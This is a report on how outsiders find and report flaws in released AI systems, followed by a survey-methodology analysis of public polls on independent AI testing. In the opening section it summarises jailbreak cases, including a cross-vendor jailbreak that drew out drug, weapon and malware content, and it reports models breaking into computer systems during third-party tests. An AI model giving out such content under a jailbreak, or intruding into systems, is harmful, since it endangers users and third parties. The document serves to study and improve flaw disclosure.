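# Public attitudes toward outside testing and flaw reporting for released AI systems

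## How outsiders find and report flaws in released AI systems

Companies test general-purpose AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, before releasing them, but people outside those companies keep finding problems afterward. Some work under contract, some look for flaws to earn cash rewards, and others are ordinary users who notice that a chatbot has done something it shouldn't. Outside testing is the deliberate search for such problems, and flaw reporting is telling someone who can fix them. Both practices come from computer security, where researchers and software makers have spent about thirty years working out rules for them, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee recount in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). The rules for AI are still new, and people disagree about some of the terms.

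### Flaws, vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and incidents

A *flaw* is any property of an AI system that leads to harmful or unintended results. Flaws include security weaknesses and unsafe behavior, and a system can have them even if nobody is attacking it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) gives the example of racial bias in medical imaging. A hospital could use biased imaging software as its maker intended and still get worse results for some patients.

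A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can exploit to make a system do what its maker meant to prevent. In November 2026, researchers got around Lockdown Mode, a protective setting in ChatGPT, and reached a user's entire chat history. OpenAI then had to patch the product, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps software makers and the people who find flaws handle security problems, described one in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The jailbreak, which its finder named Inception, worked on eight chatbots with almost the same wording and could be used to get material on drugs, weapons and malicious software.

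Strictly speaking, the jailbreak is the input and the vulnerability is the weakness it exploits, but not everyone uses the terms this way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek told the center that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". If a company accepts only vulnerability reports, whether anyone there acts on a report can depend on which term is applied.

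An *incident* is an event in which a system has caused harm or nearly did, whereas a flaw is a defect that could cause harm. In the summer of 2026, the outside testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into computer systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the break-ins as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

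Researchers define flaws and incidents differently. Cattell and colleagues count as a flaw any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so flaws are judged against the developer's own documentation. Because a developer could then escape blame by writing a narrow description, Cattell and colleagues also propose a way to add common uses that the developer did not foresee, and an independent panel to settle disputes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw more loosely, as something that allows someone or something to violate a policy, which may be unwritten. It is stricter about incidents, which must already have resulted in harm, loss or a broken policy.

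### Who does the looking

A *first party* is the developer's own staff, who have the deepest access to the system. A *second party* is an outside tester working under an agreement with the developer. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre gives as examples the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and OpenAI's red-teaming network. A *third party* has no such agreement and is independent of the developer, for example a journalist, an academic, or a doctor who uses a chatbot at work. Longpre argues for adding third parties to the in-house teams, without replacing anyone, because they are the most independent testers and by far the most numerous, with skills that no company could hire in full.

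Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a spectrum of independence with gray areas throughout. Someone who accepts the terms of a company's reward program but takes no instructions from the company is arguably in one of these gray areas.

Pollsters ask about "independent testing", meaning tests by anyone but the developer, and usually don't specify whether the tester has a contract with the company.

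Four practices recur in this field. *Red-teaming* means trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. Any of the parties can do it, before or after release.

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Longpre and Appel point out that AI developers often limit that scope to security. A *safety bounty* also covers harmful model behavior.

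In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the developer has had time to fix it. The delay keeps the details from attackers for a while, and the planned publication gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

A *safe harbor* is a promise or rule that researchers who act in good faith will not face lawsuits, prosecution or bans. It matters because many AI companies' terms of use discourage the probing that testing requires.

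### What release changes

Unlike testing before release, testing after release has no end date and no limit on who can take part. The two kinds of testing produced very different results for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In the weeks before its launch in 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards across a very broad range of requests.

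On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company complied by disabling Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specifics, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said its staff had reviewed a demonstration and were unimpressed, because the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

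Anthropic had reason to play the matter down, but the dispute was possible partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale and opened a channel for outsiders to submit jailbreaks, writing that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehavior while others unlock a wide range of harmful output. According to Quartz, the scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds and how broadly, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

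Longpre estimates that about a billion people use released AI systems, in tens of languages, and doubts that the in-house teams include a fluent speaker of each. People also use the systems in ways the developers never planned for. Some flaws therefore come to light only after release, when millions of people are using a model.

Developers also keep retraining and adjusting released models, and users usually cannot see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues note that once a developer has fixed a problem, outsiders cannot reproduce it, so the person who found it may struggle to prove it existed.

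The same model can, by chance, answer the same question differently on two tries, so Longpre and Appel want reports about a model's output to state how often the bad output appears. Everyone expects AI systems to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets through, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting.

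Flaws carry over from one developer's model to another's. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the researcher Ruth Appel attributed this to similar training data and internal designs. Many companies also build products on someone else's model, so a single flaw could recur in dozens of products and services, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore have a dozen companies to write to, rather than the one obvious company there often is for a bug in an ordinary program.

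### An invented case: one jailbreak, four chatbots

Suppose Rita, a translator, is using a chatbot to translate a crime novel into Portuguese. She phrases a request oddly, and the chatbot gives her detailed instructions for making an illegal drug, which it had refused to give the day before. She pastes the same request into three rival chatbots, and they all give her instructions too.

Rita is a third party who has found a jailbreak. As far as she knows, there has been no incident. She can keep quiet, tell one company, tell all four, or post what she found.

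She loses nothing by keeping quiet, and Longpre lists silence as a common outcome because finders are unsure where or how to report. When she says nothing, the companies miss a chance to fix the weakness, their users remain exposed to it, and the only person who benefits is the next one who finds the same wording and wants the drug.

Telling one company is better, at least for that company's customers. Its staff will *triage* her report, sorting it among the others by validity and severity, and may fix the problem. The other three chatbots will remain unchanged. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

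People who report flaws can't count on an answer. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), one security researcher complains that Anthropic marked a jailbreak as resolved, that the same prompts later worked again, and that the company ignored his messages about it. The complaint rests on his account alone.

Telling all four protects the most people but takes Rita more time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. She could instead ask a coordinator to notify all four, as happened with Inception.

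The CERT Coordination Center notified five of the seven companies on its list on March 6, 2025, and the other two later, then published its note on April 25. It wrote that various companies had made statements and altered their services, but its company-by-company record includes a statement only from DeepSeek. The center noted that it had received none from the other six, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company can fix a flaw without making a statement, so outsiders can't tell from a company's silence whether it has fixed the flaw.

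Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned the makers of several leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some never replied, and others said jailbreaks fell outside the scope of their bug bounties, Futurism reported.

Posting the jailbreak publicly takes a minute and can alert all four companies at once. It also lets Rita claim the credit first, a motive that Longpre mentions. But people who want the drug recipe learn of the jailbreak too, and can use it on four chatbots before any company has had time to act. Shared flaws do the most harm here, because early publication becomes more dangerous with each additional system that has the same weakness. Without a safe harbor, a company could also close Rita's account or threaten to sue her.

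Posting flaws publicly still has some merit. Private reports can go unanswered, and a finder whom four companies have ignored has few other ways to get them to act. Longpre told Stanford HAI that neither private emails nor public shaming ensures a fix. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on either.

Rita writes to all four companies and gives them sixty days. One thanks her and fixes the flaw within a week. One replies that its bounty does not cover jailbreaks. Two never answer. On the sixtieth day she tries her wording again. It fails on two of the chatbots and works on the other two. For one of the failures, she cannot tell whether someone fixed the flaw or she was unlucky that day. She publishes an account of the flaw without the exact wording. Some readers are grateful, while others want to know why she asked a chatbot for drug recipes. One of the companies that never answered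 suspends her account.

One question is whether most people would side with outsiders like Rita or with the companies. Another is how anyone knows, since pollsters have asked mostly about independent tests before release and seldom about reports like hers afterward. A third is whether bounties, red-teaming and reporting channels lead companies to fix the flaws outsiders find.

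## How surveys measure opinion on outside testing

Pollsters can't learn what the public thinks of outside testing just by asking whether people favor testing AI. The tester might be a company's own engineer, a government laboratory or a translator who tries an oddly phrased request, and people may judge these very differently.

### Four features of a question

Survey questions about testing vary in who does the testing (the company, the government, an independent expert or anyone at all), whether it happens before or after release, whether the company invited the tester, and whether the law requires it. If a question leaves any of these open, respondents make their own assumptions, and nobody can tell afterward what they assumed.

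Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults for their view on requiring AI companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The wording is clear that the review would be mandatory and happen before deployment, but less clear about who would do it. A company that has to arrange its own review will normally sign an agreement with the reviewer, which makes the reviewer a second party despite the "third-party" label.

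In *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two kinds of federal review before release. Companies could choose whether to submit a model under one option and had to submit it under the other. The pollster wanted to measure opinion on whether review should be required.

Survey questions about testing AI after release are rare. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about giving the government power to audit AI programs "already in use" or hire independent third parties to do so, for its report *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A companion question covered tests before release. A year later, the institute wrote a much shorter pair of questions for *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), in which new programs must pass a "government-designed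 test" and the government may audit existing ones. The shorter questions omit the hired third parties, and "government-designed" leaves open who would run the test.

In another wording, MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts about requiring big AI companies to check regularly whether their own systems could cause very serious harm.

| Question | Who tests | When | Invited by the company? | Required? |
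|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, independent review | Independent evaluators | Before release | Probably, since the company arranges it | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute, voluntary or required review | Federal government | Before release | Yes under one option, by compulsion under the other | Respondents choose |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025, tests | Government or a verified third party | Before release | No invitation needed | Yes |
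| Program for Public Consultation, 2025, audits | Government or hired third parties | After release | No invitation needed | Government may audit, but need not |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2026, audits | Government | After release | No invitation needed | Government may audit, but need not |
| MassINC Polling Group, regular checks | The company | Open | Does not apply | Yes |

The four features make 32 combinations, though some are meaningless, since a company can't test its own product uninvited. Of the rest, pollsters have concentrated on required testing before release, probably because they write questions about the bills and executive orders that politicians are discussing. None of the six wordings involves an uninvited outsider, a company that chooses to pay for reports, or a tester who could be anyone, so none covers Rita's case or bug bounties. Even the two audit questions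 differ from her case, because they concern programs that make decisions about such things as loans, hiring and insurance claims. A respondent could favor those audits without having any view on jailbreaking a chatbot.

The questions also differ in whether they specify what happens after a bad result. In the 2025 Maryland survey, a program that failed its test would not be approved, and a company would have to fix any problems an audit found. Verasight's question about independent review and the AI Policy Institute's question about whether review should be voluntary or required don't specify any consequences. Some people who support testing may not support acting on the results.

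### What each format does to the answers

Most survey questions on outside testing are support-or-oppose items, in which the pollster states a proposal and respondents rate their support or opposition on a scale. These items are quick enough to ask a dozen in a row. A known weakness is that people tend to agree with whatever proposal they are shown, particularly if it has an obvious benefit and no stated drawback. MassINC Polling Group listed nine requirements for AI companies in one grid, from yearly updates of a safety plan to fines of up to $1 million, and support ran from 77% to 91%. All nine may really be popular, but the grid can't show which of them people would give up first.

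Measured support also depends on the response scale. The Maryland respondents rated required testing before release from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and then said whether they favored or opposed it. On the scale, 70% gave it a 6 or higher, but 79% favored it when given only two options. At least 9% of respondents therefore favored the proposal even though they had rated it just tolerable or worse.

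A forced-choice question prevents respondents from agreeing with everything, but their answers then depend on the alternative the pollster offers. In one AI Policy Institute question, the alternative to formal review before release is "light-touch oversight", under which the government relies mostly on companies to test their own models and steps in mainly after problems occur. That option combines who does the testing with when it happens. Respondents who want outsiders to keep testing after release cannot say so, and will probably choose formal review as the closest option.

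Forced-choice questions differ in whether they let respondents say they are unsure. The AI Policy Institute offered "not sure", and 14% picked it when asked to choose between voluntary and required review. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation polled Republican voters on a similar subject in May 2026. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily and 12% wanted release without testing. Those figures add up to 100%, so the group seems either to have offered no "don't know" option or to have left those answers out of its percentages.

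In *Nonattitudes*, a review of research on people who answer without having an opinion, Smith (1981) reports that explicitly offering "don't know" as an answer typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 22.4% of respondents failed to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when "don't know" was offered, compared with 4.7% when it wasn't mentioned.

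Verasight asked the same 1,690 people questions with and without an opt-out in one survey. The question about independent review before release had no opt-out, and 89% supported such review. Verasight later asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56% answered that they weren't familiar enough with the situation. The comparison is rough, because a dispute about one model is harder to judge than a general principle, but it raises doubt about how many of the 89% had thought about independent evaluators before the survey.

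Pollsters also record uncertainty in different ways, so a low figure for "not sure" needs checking. In the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), "don't know" has its own code only for telephone interviews. Online respondents can skip the question, and Pew combines these skips with "don't know" answers and refusals.

In a vignette experiment, respondents judge a short story whose details vary at random. A researcher could write Rita's case in sixteen versions by varying whether she warned the companies first, whether she earned money, whether she published the exact wording and whether the terms of use forbade what she did. Because each respondent gets a version at random, any difference between the groups' judgments comes from either the changed detail or chance differences between the groups. Vignettes are therefore the best of these formats for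 finding out why people approve or disapprove. They are poor at measuring how many people approve, because the percentage applies only to that story. Respondents can also give a detail more weight in a five-sentence story than they would in the news.

Verasight ran a small experiment of this kind. Half its respondents, chosen at random, read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and the rest read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. With about 845 people in each half, a five-point gap is about the largest that chance alone would usually produce, so the name may have lowered support by a few points or not at all.

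Some pollsters brief respondents before asking their opinion. The Maryland survey of 2025 took about 20 minutes and included ten arguments on testing before release, five for and five against. Briefed respondents know what they are being asked about, but their answers show what people think after reading a briefing that the actual public has not read. Whoever writes the briefing also chooses the comparisons. In this survey, respondents read that the government already tests new drugs in the same way, and only later saw arguments against testing. The next question, on audits after release, came with a description but no arguments. People answered it with the case for testing before release fresh in their minds, and the two proposals got almost identical support.

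### Opinions on a law that did not exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, should be repealed. About a third gave a firm opinion anyway, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a university notice about a magazine story. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions".

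The interviewers, working by telephone or in person, accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not suggest it. Bishop's team then tried adding a third option, that the respondent hadn't thought much about the issue. In one experiment the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4%, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) repeated the exercise with three invented issues, giving different groups different versions of the questions. They concluded that people answer largely because the wording, and the way interviewers handle "don't know", pressure them to.

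HuffPost and the polling company YouGov asked about the same imaginary act in 2013, this time online and with "unsure" as an option. Of 334 people, 9% agreed that it should be repealed, 6% disagreed and 85% were unsure. Two other groups, of more than 600 people each, were also told who supposedly wanted the repeal. In the group told it was President Obama, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed with repeal. In the group told it was Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. These respondents still knew nothing about the act, but they could now answer based on party loyalty.

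*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policies that did not exist. The blog post *Fictitious Knowledge* (2009), which summarizes the study, notes that American researchers had mostly seen such pseudo-opinions among less educated people, whereas in Britain people with more interest in politics gave more of them.

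Asking people about red-teaming when they have never heard the term is much like asking them about the fictitious Public Affairs Act. Smith describes a similar case from the 1950s in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, where between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term used in a question still gave an opinion on the issue. If a pollster asked about "red-teaming of AI models" without explaining it, some answers would be reactions to the word "red" or to AI in general. "Bug bounty" and "safe harbor" would have the same problem. If the question also mentioned that President Trump or some AI company was in favor, the answers might mostly measure feelings about Trump or the company.

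Because respondents may not know the term "red-teaming", pollsters can describe the practice in ordinary words (someone outside the company looks for ways to make a chatbot misbehave, then tells the company) and offer a "don't know" option. They can also include something invented to see how many people claim to know it. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point* includes a fake product, "Clarity by Axiom AI", in its list of AI services that respondents might have used. A question about red-teaming could include a made-up testing practice for the same purpose.

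Polls on independent testing still have some value despite the fictitious-law studies. Most people know what a test is and why a company might go easy on its own product, so they have something to reason from, which nobody had when asked about the Public Affairs Act. I would put much less trust in a poll on details, such as whether the tester should have a contract.

Another check is whether people give the same answer twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people about AI in early 2026 and again that summer. The August edition of its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 between the two sets of answers on four questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Opinions made up on the spot would be unlikely to match that closely, though many people did change their answers. None of the four questions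 was about testing.

### What a margin of error covers

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error at 95% confidence. If they drew many random samples of the same size, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true figure. For a result near 50%, where the margin is widest, it is roughly:

margin in percentage points = 98 ÷ √(sample size) × √(design effect)

The 98 is 1.96, the number of standard errors that takes in 95% of samples, times 50, the standard error in percentage points for a sample of one. The *design effect* accounts for the precision lost to weighting. When a sample has too few young people, for example, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, which makes the result less stable than the number of interviews suggests.

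The early 2026 edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a sample of 1,330 people and a design effect of 1.68. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence (98 divided by the square root of 1,330). Multiplying by the square root of the design effect, about 1.3, raises the margin to 3.5 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 790 people.

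A simple random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Margins are larger for subgroups. The Annenberg sample included 115 independents, and with the same design effect their margin is about 12 points, so a headline about what independents think of AI could rest on a very imprecise estimate.

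A margin of error assumes that the sample was chosen at random. Annenberg's panel meets that condition reasonably well because it recruits by probability sampling. The 2025 Maryland survey used panels that people sign up for themselves, and the AI Policy Institute used web panels, yet they published margins of 3.0 and 4.2 points, respectively. Verasight mixes random recruitment with online targeting and states that it calculates its margin with the classical random sampling formula.

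Suppose 60% of the public supports a rule, but 70% of the people who join survey panels do. A poll of 1,000 panelists will show about 70% support, give or take 3 points. Polling 100,000 panelists cuts the margin of error to about 0.3 points, but the result will still be about 10 points too high. Weighting helps if panelists differ from the public in age or education, which pollsters can look up in a census, but it helps much less if they differ in how much they trust technology companies, which no census records. Random samples have a milder form of this problem because many of the people selected never answer.

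The margin of error also excludes the effects of question wording. Offering a no-opinion option changed the results of a question about the Public Affairs Act by 20 points, several times the margin of error for any full sample described here.

### Sponsors and selective release

Anthropic paid for the Massachusetts poll, and the proposed state law would bind large AI companies such as Anthropic. A sponsor's interest can affect which questions pollsters ask and in what order, though nothing suggests that anyone altered the numbers. Pollsters asked respondents how likely AI was to enable chemical, biological or nuclear harm if there were no regulations, and only then asked for their view of the law. They also asked whether to protect AI company employees who report safety problems, but not whether to protect outsiders who do the same, most likely because the questions followed the bill. The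 poll therefore can't show how Massachusetts voters would treat those outsiders.

Sponsors have more room to influence the results of a forced-choice question because they write the alternatives. AI Policy Institute (2026) reports that most voters in its June survey preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or total laissez-faire. In one of the questions behind that summary, the option of no regulation included the explanation that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Only 8% chose that option, and a milder version might have drawn more people.

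How a sponsor combines answers can also affect how strong support appears. Chronicles' *The Case of Louis Harris and Associates* criticizes a survey on changes to the civil justice system, whose reports described "very strong support" after combining people who found a change "very acceptable" with those who found it only "somewhat acceptable". Readers who have the full table can separate the two groups again.

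That is why it matters what a sponsor releases. MassINC Polling Group published the full list of questions and answers with its one-page summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute also published its full results. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave its survey of Republicans to The Hill first, so many readers will have seen the 71% figure in a headline, without the questionnaire. A poll that a sponsor never publishes because it dislikes the results is harder to detect.

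### Searching for a question about people like Rita

Two research groups have compiled databases of AI survey questions, so readers can check whether anyone has polled the public on bug bounties or on flaw reports from outsiders.

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* draws on 1,785 questions from 50 countries and sorts similar ones into 37 groups. No group covers bug bounties, red-teaming or flaw reports from outsiders. The closest group, on support for mandatory safety testing, has four questions from two countries, while 161 questions cover people's general feelings about AI.

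The search leaves out more than half of the questions. The 37 groups contain only 856, and each group has at least three questions from at least two points in time, so a question about bug bounties that a pollster asked only once would not appear.

The other database is AI SHARE, built at Purdue University with about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in January 2025, when it was not yet open to the public and its questions ran only from 2014 to 2023. The paper's review of research covers six broad themes, which include regulation and trust in companies but not outsiders' flaw reports. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, some of the same researchers (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warn that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers.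 Terminology also complicates any search, since a question about "ethical hackers" or "security researchers" could be about bug bounties without containing the phrase.

For now there is no direct polling evidence on public attitudes toward bug bounties for AI or uninvited reports of flaws in released systems. A fuller search would have to include the Roper Center's archive, which holds half a million survey questions going back to 1935, according to Tufts University's *iPOLL Databank*. The closest substitutes are the Maryland questions on government audits after release and the questions on protecting employees who speak up. In the AI Policy Institute's version of the employee question, supporters argue that employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems, an argument that overlooks people who have found such problems by using the product.

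## What polls find about independent testing and who should do it

Most Americans tell pollsters that someone other than the developer should check powerful AI systems before release. They agree much less on who should do it, and many say they have no opinion when given the option. Almost all of the polls are about testing before release or don't specify the timing, so they are only indirectly relevant to people like Rita.

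### How many people want outside review

Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, about a week after the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. Respondents rated each proposal on a four-point scale with no middle option. For independent review before deployment, 89% were in favor, with 53% choosing "strongly support" and 36% choosing "support". Also, 89% supported making companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems", including 55% of all respondents who strongly supported it.

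The disclosure question doesn't specify when the testing happens or who does it. A company could comply by publishing what its own staff found before launch, but the rule could also cover tests of a released product. This is the closest Verasight came to asking about testing after release, though nothing in the wording would have made respondents think of reports from outsiders.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the poll's dates as June 18–29, but the full results and a later Verasight summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), both give June 18–19. The first article was published on June 29, so its end date is probably the publication date, entered by mistake.

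Party made little difference. Verasight reported that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review, and 90% and 88%, respectively, supported disclosure. Age mattered more. Among people aged 65 and over, 94% supported independent review, 60% strongly, compared with 84% and 45% of people under 30. The older group also uses AI less (34% never use it, compared with 16% of people under 30), which is some evidence against the idea that people want outside review because they have had problems with AI products themselves.

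Support for letting the federal government block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk" was lower, at 81%. At least about 7% of respondents therefore wanted independent review without wanting the government to have that power. Some of them may simply dislike the federal government, which Verasight mentioned in the blocking question but not in the review question.

The same people were much less sure when asked about a real dispute. When Verasight asked whether the US government or Anthropic was the more trustworthy judge of a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to say. Republicans favored the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also leaned toward the government, even though that meant siding with the Trump administration.

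The question behind the 56% figure did not offer an independent evaluator as a choice, although 89% had endorsed that kind of tester a few questions earlier. The figure therefore does not show that most people have no idea who should test AI. Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Many people who had no view of the Anthropic case did have one on this general question, but about a third of the public had no view on either.

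Suspicion of the companies may explain some of the demand for outside review. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't know. People who think a company writes rules to suit itself have an obvious reason to want someone else to test its products, though Verasight's tables don't show whether the respondents who distrusted the proposals were the same ones who wanted outside review.

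### Two polls on the White House plan

In the spring of 2026, the White House was considering an executive order to create a formal government review of AI models before release. Two organizations polled on the idea within days of each other. The federal government would do the testing under this plan, so support for the plan is not necessarily support for testing by independent experts.

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, polled 1,000 Americans through YouGov on May 7. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. The ratio in the title is correct for supporters and opponents, but it leaves out the neutral voters.

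Among Trump voters, 90% supported the vetting, compared with 79% of Harris voters. The institute also asked about evaluating AI systems for national security and for the well-being of children and families, without presenting either as a White House policy. Support was 88% and 87%, respectively, and the two groups of voters did not differ. The White House's name probably accounts for at least part of the 11-point gap, but the institute also changed the subject of the question, so the comparison cannot isolate the name's effect.

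The institute then listed eleven kinds of harm in random order, including harms to national security, mental health, privacy and the elderly. For each one, a majority wanted AI systems evaluated for it before release. Most AI bug bounties cover a much narrower range of harms. If voters want a government examiner to look for harm to children, they may well also want companies to accept outsiders' reports of it, but the institute didn't ask about that.

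Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned Morning Consult to poll 750 Republican voters on May 8–10 (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Respondents read that President Trump was considering a plan for the federal government to test advanced systems for national security risks "before they are publicly released". About 76% supported the plan, 12% opposed it and 11% were unsure.

That is 14 points below the institute's figure among Trump voters for nearly the same proposal in the same week. Republican voters and Trump voters are not quite the same people, the answer options differed, and a test for "national security risks" may appeal to fewer people than a general safety test. Whatever the reason, one pollster's figure for Republican support is likely to differ noticeably from another's.

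Two of the group's other questions asked about independent testing, without specifying whether it would happen before or after release. In one, 85% of respondents favored requiring "independent third-party audits" to verify that systems are secure and pose no major national security risk, 7% were opposed and 8% were unsure. In the other, which asked respondents to choose an approach to oversight, 71% picked "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems", the figure The Hill reported.

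The counts for that question add up to all 750 respondents, so the pollster offered no "not sure" option, rather than offering one and omitting those answers. Between 8% and 17% of respondents chose "not sure" on three other questions about testing and oversight that offered it. The 71% therefore probably includes some people who would have chosen "not sure" if they could.

About 82% agreed that Big Tech companies developing powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves", which is hard to reconcile with the 29% who had just chosen voluntary testing or no testing standards at all. Even if everyone who did not agree with the statement was in that 29%, at least about one respondent in ten must have agreed with it and also declined to require anyone else to test the companies. A few may have had a consistent position, such as leaving enforcement to the courts, but more likely they agreed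 because the statement sounded right.

The results also depended on which alternatives were offered. In one question, the group offered a choice between a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines (50%) and a requirement that the government approve systems as safe before release (41%). Only 9% chose "neither". About 20% of the sample must therefore have accepted a strict government process in this question even though they had not chosen legally required testing when a looser approach was available.

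Americans for Responsible Innovation had a stake in the results. Rocco's announcement of them, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, mentioned that the group had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing for cyberattack and weapons risks. The group also wanted companies to pass security reviews before getting federal contracts, and a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

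The questionnaire suited that campaign. It began with a question about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, so respondents had those dangers in mind when they reached the questions on testing. Respondents also chose between a statement by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar ("We've got to let the private sector cook"), and a promise from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to make sure "that things stay safe". They preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%. A more soberly worded argument for leaving companies alone might have drawn more support than Sacks's slang.

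| Poll | Date (2026) | Who answered | Proposal | When | For | Against | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | June 18–19 | 1,690 US adults | Require independent review | Before release | 89% | 11% | No such option |
| Verasight | June 18–19 | 1,690 US adults | Require publication of test results | Open | 89% | 11% | No such option |
| Institute for Family Studies | May 7 | Voters in a sample of 1,000 Americans | White House vetting | Before release | 82% | 4% | 14% |
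| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | Federal testing | Before release | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | Require independent audits | Open | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | Independent security testing by law, against two alternatives | Open | 71% | 29% chose an alternative | No such option |

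These high numbers are less remarkable given how much support AI rules get in general. In March 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the training program Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals for regulating AI. A majority supported 17 of the 18, and 75% of all answers were favorable (80% among liberal-leaning respondents and 67% among conservative-leaning ones), according to *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025). Apparently, about three-quarters of such a group will support an AI rule if it sounds sensible. Verasight's 89% for independent review is still well above that, although the 75% comes from a small sample in three states and is only a rough benchmark for the country.

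Support ranged from 91% for labeling content to 38% for slowing the overall pace of AI development. If respondents were merely agreeing with whatever they read, slowing development would have received about as much support as the other proposals. The gap makes it more plausible that the public really does support testing, even if the exact percentage depends on the wording.

### Who should do the testing

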